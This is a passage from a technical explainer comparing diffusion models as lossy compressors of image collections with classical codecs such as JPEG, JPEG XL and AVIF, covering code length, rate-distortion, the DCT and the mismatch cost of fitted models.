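# Diffusion models as lossy compressors of image collections, compared with classical image codecs

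## Code length, distortion and how a diffusion model works

Image compression stores a picture in fewer bits than its raw pixel values. Lossy compression saves more by letting the decoded picture differ from the original. JPEG and other familiar lossy methods use hand-designed rules and compress each picture separately. Diffusion models, the neural networks behind many image generators, come from a different line of research. A diffusion model learns from a large collection of images which pictures are likely, and this information can be used to compress images.

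Suppose Ana wants to send Ben a photograph, and both already have the same decoder, the program that turns a short file back into an image. Ana doesn't need to send any information that the decoder already contains. If the decoder held a numbered list of a million photographs, including hers, she could send just a 20-bit number. If it held only general facts about photographs, such as that neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, she would have to send much more. A trained diffusion model may contain either kind of information, and also an intermediate kind, patterns that are common in its training collection and rarer elsewhere. Measuring how many bits each kind saves, and whether there is still a saving once the size of the decoder is counted, requires a few quantities from information theory.

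### Probability and file length

A codec is a matched pair of programs, an encoder that produces the file and a decoder that reads it. Suppose Ana always sends Ben one of four pictures, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. She can give them the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. No codeword is the beginning of another, so Ben always knows where one ends. The lengths are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, which is exactly −log₂ p for each picture. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that, in general, the best code uses about −log₂ p bits for an item of probability p. This number is called the item's code length, and it grows by one bit each time the probability is halved.

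Real probabilities are rarely exact powers of two. Arithmetic coding handles this by assigning each possible message an interval between 0 and 1 whose width equals the message's probability, then sending just enough binary digits to identify a point inside it. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (Yang, Mandt and Theis, 2022) gives the overhead as at most about two bits for the entire message. This is negligible for an image file, so a probability can be converted directly into a file size.

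The average code length under the best possible code is the entropy of the source:

H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

For the four pictures it is 1.75 bits. But nobody has the true distribution P of photographs. A codec has to work with some model Q, and its average cost is then the cross-entropy:

H(P, Q) = −Σ P(x) log₂ Q(x)

The excess over the entropy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

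KL(P ‖ Q) = H(P, Q) − H(P) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

The KL divergence is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise. In compression, it is the average number of extra bits Ana uses per picture because her codec has the wrong probabilities. If her codec treats the four pictures as equally likely, she uses 2 bits per picture, 0.25 more than the minimum average. If it has the probabilities in reverse order, she uses an average of 2.625 bits, which is worse than having no information about the pictures. A model fitted to one collection can therefore waste bits on another.

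### Coding with loss

Reproducing an image exactly takes many bits, and most of them encode detail that no viewer would miss. Yang and colleagues report that lossy codecs for images, sound and video routinely use at least ten times fewer bits than exact reproduction, with no visible or audible harm. These codecs introduce distortion, which is the distance between the decoded image and the original.

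File size is usually given in bits per pixel (bpp), the number of bits in the file divided by the number of pixels. A raw colour image takes 24 bpp, 8 bits for each of the red, green and blue values. At 768 by 512 pixels, a raw image takes about 1.2 megabytes, while the same image at 0.1 bpp takes under 5 kilobytes. Papers on generative models more often give bits per dimension, the number of bits divided by the number of stored values. A colour image has three values per pixel, so 1 bit per dimension equals 3 bpp.

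For distortion the usual measure is the mean squared error (MSE) over all pixel values, restated in decibels as the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀ (255² / MSE)

A higher PSNR means the decoded image is closer to the original. A root-mean-square error of 10 on the scale from 0 to 255 gives a PSNR of about 28 dB, and doubling the MSE lowers it by about 3 dB.

Shannon also found the limit on how far the two can fall together. Write X for the original, X̂ for the decoded image and d for the distortion measure. The rate-distortion function is

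R(D) = min I(X; X̂), over all ways of producing X̂ from X with average d(X, X̂) ≤ D

Here I(X; X̂) is the mutual information, the average number of bits that knowing X̂ saves in describing X. R(D) depends only on the source and the distortion measure, not on the codec. It cannot rise as D grows, because any code that meets a stricter distortion limit also meets a looser one. Reaching R(D) generally requires coding very long runs of images jointly, which takes too much computation to be practical, so practical codecs that handle one image at a time use more bits than R(D) at the same distortion.

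### Why a low PSNR can look good

A compressed file might record that a region of an image is gravel but not where each stone lies. The decoder with the lowest squared error outputs the average of every arrangement of stones that fits the file, which is a smooth grey patch. A second decoder could draw one plausible arrangement at random. Its error is larger because its stones are in the wrong places. The original and the reconstruction vary independently around the same mean, so their variances add and the squared error is exactly twice that of the grey patch. PSNR therefore drops by 3 dB, although the picture looks far better.

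Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, generalized this result. They define perceptual quality, which much of the later literature calls realism, as the distance between the distribution of a codec's decoded images and the distribution of real ones. If the two distributions match, an observer shown a real or a decoded image at random can do no better than chance at telling which it is. They proved that perfect realism never requires more than double the MSE at the same bit rate. They also proved that, outside of special cases, achieving it requires a higher bit rate or more distortion. This holds for almost any distortion measure, so replacing PSNR with a better one would not remove the conflict.

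Their theorem gives the factor of two as an upper bound. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (Chen and Khisti, 2026) explains that the factor is exact for squared error when the realism requirement covers whole sequences of images and the encoder and decoder share no random numbers. A codec can do better with shared random numbers, which is one reason for the interest in diffusion. A realistic codec that trails a distortion-minimising one by 3 dB at equal file size has therefore not necessarily wasted any bits.

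Realistic output alone is little evidence that a codec works well, though. Blau and Michaeli point out that a decoder could ignore its input and output a random real photograph. Ben would then receive perfectly realistic pictures without Ana sending any bits, but they would not be her pictures.

Nobody can compute the distance between two distributions of photographs directly, so most papers estimate it with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced. The procedure feeds real and generated (or decoded) images through Inception, a network trained to recognise objects, and takes the list of numbers the network computes for each image. It then summarises each set by a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, as if the numbers followed a Gaussian distribution:

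FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better, and zero means only that the means and covariances match.

That is a weaker condition than it sounds. Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, scored real photographs as though a model had generated them. They compared subsets of the training images of ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million, with the full set. A subset of 10,000 had an FID of 4.13 and one of 50,000 had an FID of 0.85. Both contain only real photographs, so the difference comes from sample size alone, and FIDs from papers that used different numbers of images are not comparable. The experiment also implies that a model that only returned memorised training images could get an excellent FID. Compression raises a further problem, because texture and sharpness are among the first things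 a lossy codec damages, and networks trained for recognition learn to disregard both, as *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) argues.

### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model adds noise to a picture until it is unrecognizable, which is easy, and trains a network to do the harder task of recovering a picture from noise a little at a time. Most of the compression work builds on the version described in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020).

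The easy direction is the forward process. From a clean image x₀ it produces a noisy version for each time t from 1 to 1,000:

xₜ = aₜ x₀ + sₜ ε

Here ε is Gaussian noise, drawn independently for every pixel value. As t increases, aₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0, and sₜ rises so that aₜ² + sₜ² = 1. In Ho and colleagues' schedule, aₜ is 0.28 and sₜ is 0.96 at the halfway point, and aₜ is about 0.006 by the last step. Adding noise involves no learning, and the formula gives the noisy picture at any t directly.

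Training repeats one small exercise. The training program picks an image from the collection, a random t and some random noise, and mixes them by the formula. The network receives xₜ and t, and outputs an estimate of the noise. The program then adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error of that estimate. Predicting the noise and predicting the clean image amount to the same thing, because each gives the other:

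x̂₀ = (xₜ − sₜ ε̂) / aₜ

Under squared error, a perfect network would output the average of all clean images that could lie behind xₜ, weighted by how probable each one is, as Yang and Mandt (2026) explain in their review *Advances in Diffusion-Based Generative Compression*. This average is sharp when there is little noise, because only nearly identical images qualify, and becomes a blur under heavy noise, when a great many do. Which images count as probable depends on the training collection, so information about the collection enters the model through this weighting.

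Because the one-shot estimate is blurry, generating an image takes many steps. Sampling, the reverse process, begins with pure noise x₁₀₀₀ and repeats

xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − (βₜ / sₜ) ε̂) / √(1 − βₜ) + σₜ z

where βₜ is the variance of the noise that the forward process adds at step t, z is fresh noise and σₜ sets its strength (the last step leaves it out). Each pass removes a little of the estimated noise and puts a smaller random amount back. Large shapes settle first and fine detail last. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, treat this coarse-to-fine order as a distinctive feature of the whole family.

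The reverse process can also start from a partly noised image. Ho and colleagues added noise to photographs of faces and ran the process several times from each noisy image. The results shared only large-scale features when t was large, but differed only in fine details when t was small. A noisy image is thus a partial description of a picture, and it specifies more of the picture when t is smaller. The DiffC codec is based on sending such a noisy image in few bits.

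Each reverse step is a Gaussian distribution for xₜ₋₁ given xₜ, and together the steps give every image a probability and therefore a code length. That probability is too hard to compute exactly, so Ho and colleagues use an upper bound on the code length. The bound adds one KL divergence per step, between the distribution given the clean image and the one the network predicts, plus the code length needed to specify the exact pixel values at the end.

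Ho and colleagues evaluated the bound on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel colour images. The model with the best-looking samples needed at most 3.75 bits per dimension on held-out images (images from the same source not used in training), compared with 8 for raw storage. The best competitor they compared needed 2.80, so the model was mediocre as a lossless compressor. Of the 3.75 bits, the first 1.78 gave a picture with a typical error of 0.95 on the scale from 0 to 255, a PSNR of nearly 49 dB. The other 1.97, more than half of the total, corrected an error no viewer could see. They concluded that diffusion models are excellent lossy compressors. The split supports this, though the images were tiny and the rates were well above those at which lossy codecs normally work.

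In these experiments, training images took 3.72 bits per dimension to encode, only 0.03 fewer than held-out images. The difference is about 92 bits per image, so the model hardly memorised the average training image, although it may have memorised a few images much more strongly. When Ho and colleagues trained on the code-length bound itself, code length improved slightly, to 3.70 bits per dimension, but FID worsened from 3.17 to 13.51. A model tuned for either code length or visual quality may therefore be poor at the other.

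### Latent diffusion

Running a network hundreds of times over every pixel of a large photograph is slow, and much of the computation goes into that same invisible detail. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) splits the work between two models. The first is an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained before the second model. Its encoder shrinks an image to a smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and its decoder restores the image from the latent in a single pass. The training penalises visible differences and unrealistic patches as well as pixel errors, to keep the restored images from going blurry. The second model is an ordinary diffusion model, except that it adds and removes noise in latents instead of pixels.

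If the encoder shrinks each side of a 512 by 512 colour image by a factor of 8 and keeps four numbers per position, it reduces the image from 786,432 values to 16,384. The latent is not yet a compressed file, because its values are finely graded numbers that still need coding. But the autoencoder has already discarded most of the detail the eye would not notice. It learned what to discard from a collection of images, so its weights also hold part of the shared information and should be counted in the decoder's size.

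Yang and Mandt point out that a compressor built on this arrangement cannot reconstruct an image better than its autoencoder can. If the decoder garbles small lettering, spending more bits on the latent will not fix it. This hardly matters at very low bit rates, where the file is too small to hold such detail. At higher rates, the autoencoder limits the quality of a latent codec, while the PSNR of a codec like JPEG keeps rising as bits are added.

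## How classical codecs compress one image at a time

The JPEG standard, *Digital Compression and Coding of Continuous-Tone Still Images* (International Telecommunication Union, 1992), describes a fixed series of steps with no learned weights. Most of these steps save bits only because nearly all photographs share certain regularities, which the designers accounted for by hand.

### From pixels to a JPEG file

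A pixel's red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together, because a brighter spot is usually brighter in all three. A JPEG encoder normally converts them to one brightness value, Y = 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B, and two colour values, Cb and Cr, which measure how much blue and red differ from Y. The eye is less sensitive to fine detail in colour than in brightness, so encoders commonly keep only one Cb and one Cr value for each 2×2 block of pixels. This chroma subsampling halves the data, from three values per pixel to one and a half.

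The encoder then cuts each of the three planes into blocks of 8 by 8 values, subtracts 128 from every value to centre the range on zero, and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT):

F(u, v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σₓ Σᵧ f(x, y) cos[(2x + 1)uπ/16] cos[(2y + 1)vπ/16]

Here f(x, y) is the value in column x and row y, C(0) is 1/√2, and C is 1 otherwise. Each of the 64 results, called coefficients, gives the strength of one fixed wave pattern in the block. F(0, 0) is eight times the block's average. The patterns vary faster from left to right as u increases, and faster from top to bottom as v increases.

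The DCT turns a block's 64 pixel values into 64 coefficients, so it doesn't reduce the amount of data by itself. It makes photographs easier to compress because neighbouring pixels are usually alike, and a block of similar pixels has a few large coefficients for the slow waves and tiny ones for the fast waves. In a block of television static, all 64 coefficients would be about equally large, so the transform wouldn't help.

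Most of the loss happens in the next step, quantisation. The encoder divides each coefficient by a step size from a table and rounds the result to a whole number, and the decoder multiplies that number by the same step size. The ITU gives example tables based on experiments on the smallest differences viewers can notice. The steps for brightness range from 10 for a slow wave to 121 for a fast one. In the colour table, 51 of the 64 steps are 99, so fine colour detail rarely survives. Halving all the steps usually makes the decoded image nearly indistinguishable from the original.

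After rounding, most coefficients are zero, especially those for fast waves. The encoder reads the block in a zigzag from the slowest wave to the fastest, which gathers the zeros into long runs. For each nonzero coefficient, it writes one symbol giving both the number of zeros just skipped and the number of bits the value needs, followed by the value itself. An end-of-block marker replaces the last run of zeros. For the block's average, the encoder writes only the change from the previous block, because adjacent blocks tend to have similar brightness.

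Finally, Huffman coding gives the most common symbols the shortest codewords, as in the code for Ana's four pictures. The ITU derived its example codewords from the average statistics of a large set of images. JPEG therefore draws on a collection, but it takes only a few hundred codeword lengths from it, and these are the same for a portrait and a street scene.

### One block in numbers

Suppose a block shows clear sky. Its brightness is 129 at the top-left pixel and rises by 3 with each column and by 2 with each row, up to 164 at the bottom right. Storing the 64 values directly would take 512 bits. With the example table for brightness, the largest coefficients are as follows.

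| Wave pattern | Coefficient | Step | Stored number | Decoded coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, F(0, 0) | 148.0 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Slowest horizontal, F(1, 0) | −54.7 | 11 | −5 | −55 |
| Slowest vertical, F(0, 1) | −36.4 | 12 | −3 | −36 |
| Faster horizontal, F(3, 0) | −5.7 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Faster vertical, F(0, 3) | −3.8 | 14 | 0 | 0 |

The other 59 coefficients are all smaller than 2 and also round to zero. The decoder rebuilds the block from the three nonzero coefficients, and every pixel is within 2 of its original value.

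If the block to the left has the same slope, the encoder stored its average as −3 and now writes a change of 12. With the example codewords, this change takes 7 bits, the coefficients −5 and −3 take 6 and 4, and the end-of-block marker takes 4. The total is 21 bits, or 0.33 bpp for the brightness plane. Where colour changes slowly, the two colour planes add little, because one block of each covers the area of four brightness blocks.

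A sharp edge takes more bits. Suppose the left half of a block has a brightness of 100 and the right half 180, next to a flat block of 100. This block takes 69 bits, though it is as easy to describe in words as the sky. An edge needs fast waves as well as slow ones, and the example tables assign codewords of up to 16 bits to isolated fast coefficients, which are rare in photographs. The decoded halves also have faint ripples, up to 3 levels from their true values. With larger quantisation steps, these ripples become the halo that often surrounds lettering in heavily compressed JPEGs.

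With these tables, even a block with no detail and the same average as its neighbour takes 6 bits, so brightness alone needs at least 0.09 bpp in any image.

### What later codecs added

JPEG 2000 replaced the blocks with a wavelet transform. This filters a whole image, or a large tile of one, into a half-size version plus the detail needed to restore the full size, then repeats the process on the half-size version several times. It relies on the same regularity as the DCT, since most detail values in a smooth region are close to zero. Strong compression produces blur rather than visible block edges, because there are no small blocks. *The JPEG XL Image Coding System* (Sneyers, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2025) describes JPEG 2000's gain in compression over JPEG as modest, especially at the qualities for which people normally used JPEG.

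Later image codecs borrowed heavily from video codecs. A video codec has to store some frames without referring to other frames, so video engineers also worked on compressing single images. BPG (2014) is a file format for single frames coded with the video codec HEVC (H.265). AVIF (2019) does the same with AV1. VVC, the 2020 successor to HEVC, can also code single images.

These codecs predict each block before they transform it. When the decoder reaches a block, it already has the pixels above and to the left. The encoder picks a direction, extends those pixels across the block in that direction, and codes only the difference between this prediction and the real block. HEVC offers 33 directions and VVC 65. If the sharp edge in the example continues down from the block above, copying the row of pixels just above the block downwards reproduces the edge almost perfectly. The file then needs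 only a few bits, instead of JPEG's 69, to specify the direction and indicate that there is nothing to correct.

Block sizes also became flexible. JPEG XL, standardised in 2021 and 2022, has transforms from 8 by 8 to 256 by 256 pixels, so one block can cover an area of smooth sky that JPEG would split into about a thousand. Its encoder can also use coarser quantisation steps in some parts of an image than in others. JPEG applies the same quantisation table everywhere, so improving one difficult region means using more bits across the whole image.

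The last improvement is better use of symbol probabilities. A Huffman codeword takes at least one bit, even for a symbol so predictable that it ideally needs only a tenth of a bit. Arithmetic coding avoids this waste. In BPG, VVC and AVIF, it also adapts to the image. The encoder and decoder update their probabilities in the same way after each symbol, and they keep separate probabilities for different contexts, such as whether nearby coefficients were zero. Near the bottom of a photograph of a brick wall, the probabilities fit brick well. JPEG XL gets a similar benefit by measuring the image's statistics first and storing them in the file, with up to 255 separate sets of probabilities for fine detail. It uses these probabilities in a fast relative of arithmetic coding.

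JPEG XL can also repack an existing JPEG file without changing any of its quantised coefficients. According to Sneyers and colleagues, this makes the file about 20% smaller. The decoded picture is identical, so the saving comes entirely from better probability estimates and better coding of the same coefficients.

Sneyers and colleagues, who include the designers of JPEG XL, estimate that it makes files about half the size of JPEG's, after three decades of hand design. The advantage of newer codecs depends on the picture. In tests with human viewers, JPEG XL did best on portraits, followed by AVIF, WebP (an older format from Google) and JPEG, with gaps of roughly 10–15% at each step. On landscapes and natural textures, AVIF and WebP sometimes did worse than JPEG. At low quality, where diffusion codecs are most often tested, AVIF matches or beats JPEG XL on automatic quality measures.

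### Starting afresh with every image

After encoding the photograph of the brick wall, the codec discards the probabilities it built up. It begins the next image with the same starting values or stores that image's own statistics in its file. Suppose an office stores a thousand passport portraits, all framed alike against the same grey wall. Each file has to specify the wall and the eye position again, so the thousand portraits take about a thousand times as many bits as one.

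JPEG XL can store a recurring shape, such as a letter or an icon, once and paste it wherever it occurs. In an example from Sneyers and colleagues, this cut a lossless file from 162 to 87 kilobytes. But JPEG XL can copy these shapes only from images inside the same file.

Treating each image separately also has advantages. The decoder is a small, fast program, typically a few megabytes or less, and never needs to change when new kinds of pictures appear. Sneyers and colleagues timed several codecs on a laptop with an 11-megapixel photograph at about 1.45 bpp. A widely used JPEG decoder processed more than 400 million pixels per second on one core. With six cores, JPEG XL decoded about 250 million pixels per second and AVIF about 120 million, so AVIF took about a tenth of a second to decode the photograph. Encoding can take much longer because the encoder has many options to try, and AVIF's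 slowest setting took about 27 seconds.

A classical codec also needs no training set. It can compress an X-ray or a circuit diagram, though less efficiently if the image has many sharp edges. Its decoder cannot reveal private photographs because it contains none.

A classical codec's errors are also usually easy to recognise, because blocks, ripples and blur show a viewer that detail is missing. JBIG2, a standard for black-and-white scans, is an exception. It can store the shape of a character once and reuse it wherever a similar shape appears. In 2013 it emerged that some Xerox photocopiers using JBIG2 had been altering numbers in scanned documents such as construction plans, for example by replacing a 6 with an 8. The wrong digits were crisp, so nothing on the page suggested an error. Sneyers and colleagues recount that government institutions in Germany and Switzerland later recommended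 against using JBIG2. When a decoder fills in plausible detail from a store of shapes, viewers can miss errors that they would have noticed in a blurry picture.

### Classical methods that use other images

Video codecs save most of their bits by predicting frames from other frames. They store only an occasional frame, called an I-frame, on its own. For each block of a predicted frame, or P-frame, the encoder finds a similar block in a frame the decoder already has. It sends the displacement between the two blocks and codes the remaining difference.

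This works only if the two blocks match closely, pixel by pixel. Suppose the values in both blocks vary around the same mean with variance σ², and their correlation is ρ. The difference between them then has variance

Var(X − Y) = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

Copying therefore reduces the variance only if ρ is above ½. When quantisation is fine, each halving of the variance saves about half a bit per value. At a correlation of 0.95, which neighbouring video frames can easily reach, the saving is about 1.7 bits per value. At zero correlation, copying uses half a bit more per value than coding the block alone, so a good encoder would not use the other image. Portraits of two different people have eyes in similar places, but their eyelashes and pores do not line up, so copying saves few bits on those details.

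Photo albums fall between these two cases. In *Photo Album Compression for Cloud Storage Using Local Features*, Shi, Sun and Wu (2014) arranged similar photographs into an artificial video and predicted each from others in the sequence. Because the camera had moved and the light had changed between shots, their method first warped the reference photograph to fit the new one and corrected its brightness, then matched blocks as a video codec does.

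The reported savings from compressing similar images together are moderate. *Compression of Similar Images* (2012), a thesis from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, found gains of up to 30%. *Lossless compression of JPEG coded photo albums* reported an average saving of more than 12% over separate JPEG files, with every file exactly recoverable. JPEG XL's repacking saves about 20% while compressing each file on its own. The 12% and 20% figures come from different test images, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that much of the waste in a JPEG file can be removed without using the other photos in the album.

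Opening a single photograph from an album stored as video is also slow. If each photograph depends on the one before it, showing the tenth means decoding the previous nine. In *Cloud-Scale Image Compression Through Content Deduplication*, Perra and Frahm (2014) give the need for quick access to any photograph as an important reason why cloud services continued to use JPEG. In their proposed system, a server keeps a fixed reference set of tens or hundreds of millions of photographs. For each upload, it computes a 512-bit summary of the picture's general appearance and finds the reference photographs with the closest summaries. It pairs each of these with the upload in a two-frame video, with the upload as the second frame. It keeps the best result and stores only the bits for the second frame and a pointer to the first. Opening a photograph never requires decoding a long chain, but an upload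 with no close match compresses less well.

However, the decoder needs access to the entire reference set, which is a much larger version of Ana and Ben's numbered list of photographs. A data centre can store the set, but it is too large for a phone.

Another approach is to send only a description of the picture and have a server rebuild it. In *Cloud-Based Image Coding for Mobile Devices* (Yue, Sun, Yang and Wu, 2013), the phone uploads a shrunken copy of a photograph and a list of its distinctive local features. The server searches a database for images with matching features and assembles the full-size picture from pieces of them. In *Cloud-based distributed image coding*, Song, Peng and colleagues object that reconstruction from such features cannot guarantee correct pixels. Perra and Frahm point out that the method also fails when the database has no similar picture. This is more likely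 for a photograph of a family's kitchen than for one of the Eiffel Tower.

All these schemes copy pixels from particular photographs, so they save bits when a scene repeats but gain far less from what portraits of different people have in common. *Globally Variance-Constrained Sparse Representation and Its Application in Image Set Coding* (2016) described an encoder that instead learned a dictionary of small patterns from similar images and built each new patch by combining a few of them. On sets of similar images, it achieved lower distortion at a given file size than JPEG, JPEG 2000 and HEVC, including HEVC with prediction between images.

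## Why a model fitted to a collection needs fewer bits

A dictionary of small patterns learned from portraits saves bits on a portrait of someone new, because portraits share patterns that most pictures lack. A probability model can do the same for patterns of any size, and the number of bits saved follows from the definition of code length.

### The mismatch cost

If the images in a collection follow a distribution P and a codec uses a model Q, the average code length is the cross-entropy, which is the entropy plus the KL divergence:

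H(P, Q) = H(P) + KL(P ‖ Q)

The entropy H(P) depends only on the images, so a better model can reduce only the KL divergence, which is the average number of extra bits per image caused by the mismatch between the model and the images. Moving from a generic model G to a fitted model F therefore saves KL(P ‖ G) − KL(P ‖ F) bits per image on average. If F fits perfectly, the saving is KL(P ‖ G). Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021) point out in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* that minimising the divergence is equivalent to maximising the probability that the model gives to the data, because the entropy is constant. Training a model to maximise this probability is therefore the same task as shortening its files.

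Consider a single yes-or-no feature, whether a picture has a white background. In a collection of passport photos the probability is 0.95. A generic model, fitted to pictures of all kinds, puts it at 0.2. The generic code then uses 2.32 bits for a white background and 0.32 bits for any other, while the fitted code uses 0.07 and 4.32 bits. The averages are:

| Pictures | Generic model | Fitted model |
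|---|---|---|
| Passport photos (95% white) | 2.22 bits | 0.29 bits |
| Ordinary pictures (20% white) | 0.72 bits | 3.47 bits |

The fitted model saves 1.94 bits on each passport photo and uses 2.75 extra bits on each ordinary picture, so it is better only if passport photos make up more than about 59% of the pictures. Two bits is a small saving, but a photograph has thousands of features like this one, and if they are independent, their savings add up.

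A decoder that holds both models can avoid most of the waste. One extra bit at the start of each file can indicate which model to use, so each picture takes at most one bit more than it would with the better model.

A specialised model can save only a limited number of bits over a very good broad one. Suppose a broad model matched the distribution of all web images exactly, and passport photos made up a millionth of them. The broad model would give each passport photo at least a millionth of the probability that a perfect passport model gives it, so it would need at most log₂(1,000,000), or about 20, extra bits for the whole photo. Real generic codecs need far more extra bits on specialised collections because their size and training are limited and their training sets contain few rare pictures, not because they are broad.

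### Two distant pixels

Lossy codecs gain in the same way. Suppose the passport photos are all framed alike, and consider one pixel in the left iris and one in the right. Across the collection, the brightness of each pixel has variance 1 (in suitable units), and the two have a correlation of 0.95 because most people's eyes match. The codec must reproduce each pixel with a mean squared error D of 0.01. If the values are Gaussian, the rate-distortion function for one pixel of variance σ² is ½ log₂(σ² / D). Coding the pixels separately therefore takes ½ log₂(100) = 3.32 bits each, or 6.64 bits in total.

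A codec that handles both pixels together can replace the values x and y by (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. These are uncorrelated, with variances of 1.95 and 0.05, and the change leaves the total squared error as it was. They need 3.80 and 1.16 bits, or 4.96 in total. The saving is

−½ log₂(1 − 0.95²) = 1.68 bits

This is also the KL divergence between the true distribution of the pair and a model that treats the two pixels as independent, so it again measures the extra bits needed when the model doesn't match the data.

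JPEG cannot make this saving, because the two eyes lie in different 8 by 8 blocks and the only value it predicts from another block is the average. VVC's predictions reach further, but they extend neighbouring pixels, and the bridge of the nose separates the eyes. A model fitted to the collection can link the two positions directly. But its code wastes bits on pictures where the two pixels are unrelated. With fine quantisation, it would need nearly 12 more bits than coding them separately.

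Learned codecs generally apply these probabilities to a latent instead of to pixels. They usually round the latent's values and store them by arithmetic coding with the learned probabilities. In *TerraCodec*, Costa Watanabe, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) write the average file size as the cross-entropy between the true and learned distributions of the rounded values, so the mismatch identity holds for the latent too. Training also changes the encoder so that the latent is easier to predict.

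DiffC and related codecs send a random noisy description Y of the image X instead of rounded values. For these, Yang and Mandt give the cost, apart from a small overhead, as the average KL divergence between the distribution of Y for the given image and the model's distribution Q for Y. This average splits in the same way:

average KL(P(Y | X) ‖ Q) = I(X; Y) + KL(P(Y) ‖ Q)

The mutual information is the price of describing the image at that level of noise, and the remainder is the mismatch cost.

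### Telling the sources of saving apart

A trained model can save bits by using regularities that nearly all natural images share, and others that are common in its training collection but rarer elsewhere. Memorisation can also save bits, but only on the memorised images. The savings available therefore depend on the test images.

| Test images | What can save bits |
|---|---|
| Other collections | General regularities |
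| Held-out images from the training collection | General and collection regularities |
| The training images themselves | Both kinds of regularity, and memorisation |

Some collections have less entropy than others, so the average code lengths in different rows are not directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10, the collection of small colour images on which Ho and colleagues tested their diffusion model. The model needed 3.12 bits per dimension for held-out CIFAR-10 images but only 2.13 for photographs of house numbers, which were not in its training set but are easier to code.

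A sound experiment therefore codes the same held-out images with a classical codec, a model trained on a different collection, and a model trained on other images from their own collection. The cleanest way to measure memorisation is to compare two models that differ only in whether a given image was in the training set.

Zhang and colleagues provide most of this comparison for lossless coding. On held-out CIFAR-10 images, the classical codec FLIF needed 4.19 bits per dimension. Their own codec needed 3.51 when trained on small ImageNet images and 3.25 when trained on CIFAR-10. Each image has 3,072 values, so the ImageNet-trained codec saved about 2,090 bits per image over FLIF, and training on CIFAR-10 instead saved about 800 more. By this measure, nearly three quarters of the total saving came from general regularities. That share is approximate because ImageNet contains many of the same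 animals and vehicles as CIFAR-10, so some of what counts here as general may be more specific. FLIF is also at a disadvantage on tiny images because they give it little data to adapt to. On full-size ImageNet photographs, the gap between FLIF and the learned codec shrank to between 0.2 and 0.3 bits per dimension.

Other models transfer less well to new collections. L3C, another learned codec in the same comparison, needed 4.97 bits per dimension on small ImageNet images after training on CIFAR-10, more than FLIF's 4.52.

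Comparing two versions of a model shows which patterns carry over to other collections. One version predicted each pixel from everything decoded before it, and the other only from pixels within a distance of three. After training on CIFAR-10, the unrestricted version needed 0.13 fewer bits per dimension on held-out CIFAR-10 images. The two tied on house numbers and differed by 0.02 on faces. When the training images were greyscale pictures of clothing, widening the window from two pixels to five reduced the bits per dimension from 2.93 to 2.88 on clothing but raised them from 1.48 to 1.51 on handwritten digits. Short-range patterns thus mostly carried over to other collections, while longer-range ones, such as matching eyes, mostly helped within the training collection.

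More recent work on larger images agrees. In *LUMI*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a large language model with fixed weights to predict pixel values, and trained only small networks that feed pixels in and read probabilities out. They either trained these networks on the same kind of image as the test or on the two other kinds. The lossless file sizes in bits per pixel, for the version built on the language model Qwen, were:

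| Test images | JPEG XL | Trained on the other two kinds | Trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 8.95 | 8.68 | 8.63 |
| Tissue slides | 10.89 | 10.15 | 10.08 |
| Satellite images | 8.03 | 7.94 | 7.88 |

Training on the right kind of image saved at most 0.07 bpp. This codec treats each patch of 16 by 16 pixels separately, so it can't use the layout of a whole picture, and the training sets held only between 4 and 30 images. The experiment was therefore unlikely to reveal much benefit from regularities across a collection. A competing method, which writes pixel values as text and adjusts the language model itself, depended more on the kind of image it was trained on. On satellite images it needed 8.01 bpp after training on them and 8.81 after training on the other two kinds, which is worse than JPEG XL.

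### Codecs for one kind of picture

For lossy coding, *DANICE* (Katakol, Herranz and colleagues, 2021) took a learned codec trained on varied photographs and fine-tuned it, continuing its training on a narrower collection. On faces, the original codec needed 19% more bits than the fine-tuned one at the same PSNR, and JPEG 2000 needed 47% more. On street scenes filmed from a car, the figures were 24% and 25%. The original codec therefore clearly beat JPEG 2000 on faces even before fine-tuning, while on street scenes nearly all of the fine-tuned codec's advantage over JPEG 2000 came from fitting the collection. The codec was deliberately small, and JPEG 2000 beat it on varied photographs, so a stronger general codec would probably gain less from fine-tuning.

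Even within a collection of faces, some groups have more in common. *Switchable Token-Specific Codebook Quantization For Face Image Compression* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to save bits. Some learned codecs describe an image by a list of tokens, each pointing to an entry in a shared codebook of small visual patterns. With 256 tokens and 4,096 entries, each pointer takes 12 bits and the image takes 3,072. If the decoder instead has 256 codebooks of 256 entries, each suited to a group of similar faces, choosing a codebook takes 8 bits and each pointer takes another 8. The total is 2,056 bits, a third less, provided that the chosen codebook describes the face as well as the large one did. The full method also gives each token position its own entries. In tests where face-recognition software was about 87% accurate, it needed 0.0157 bits per pixel, compared with 0.0234 for an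 earlier codec.

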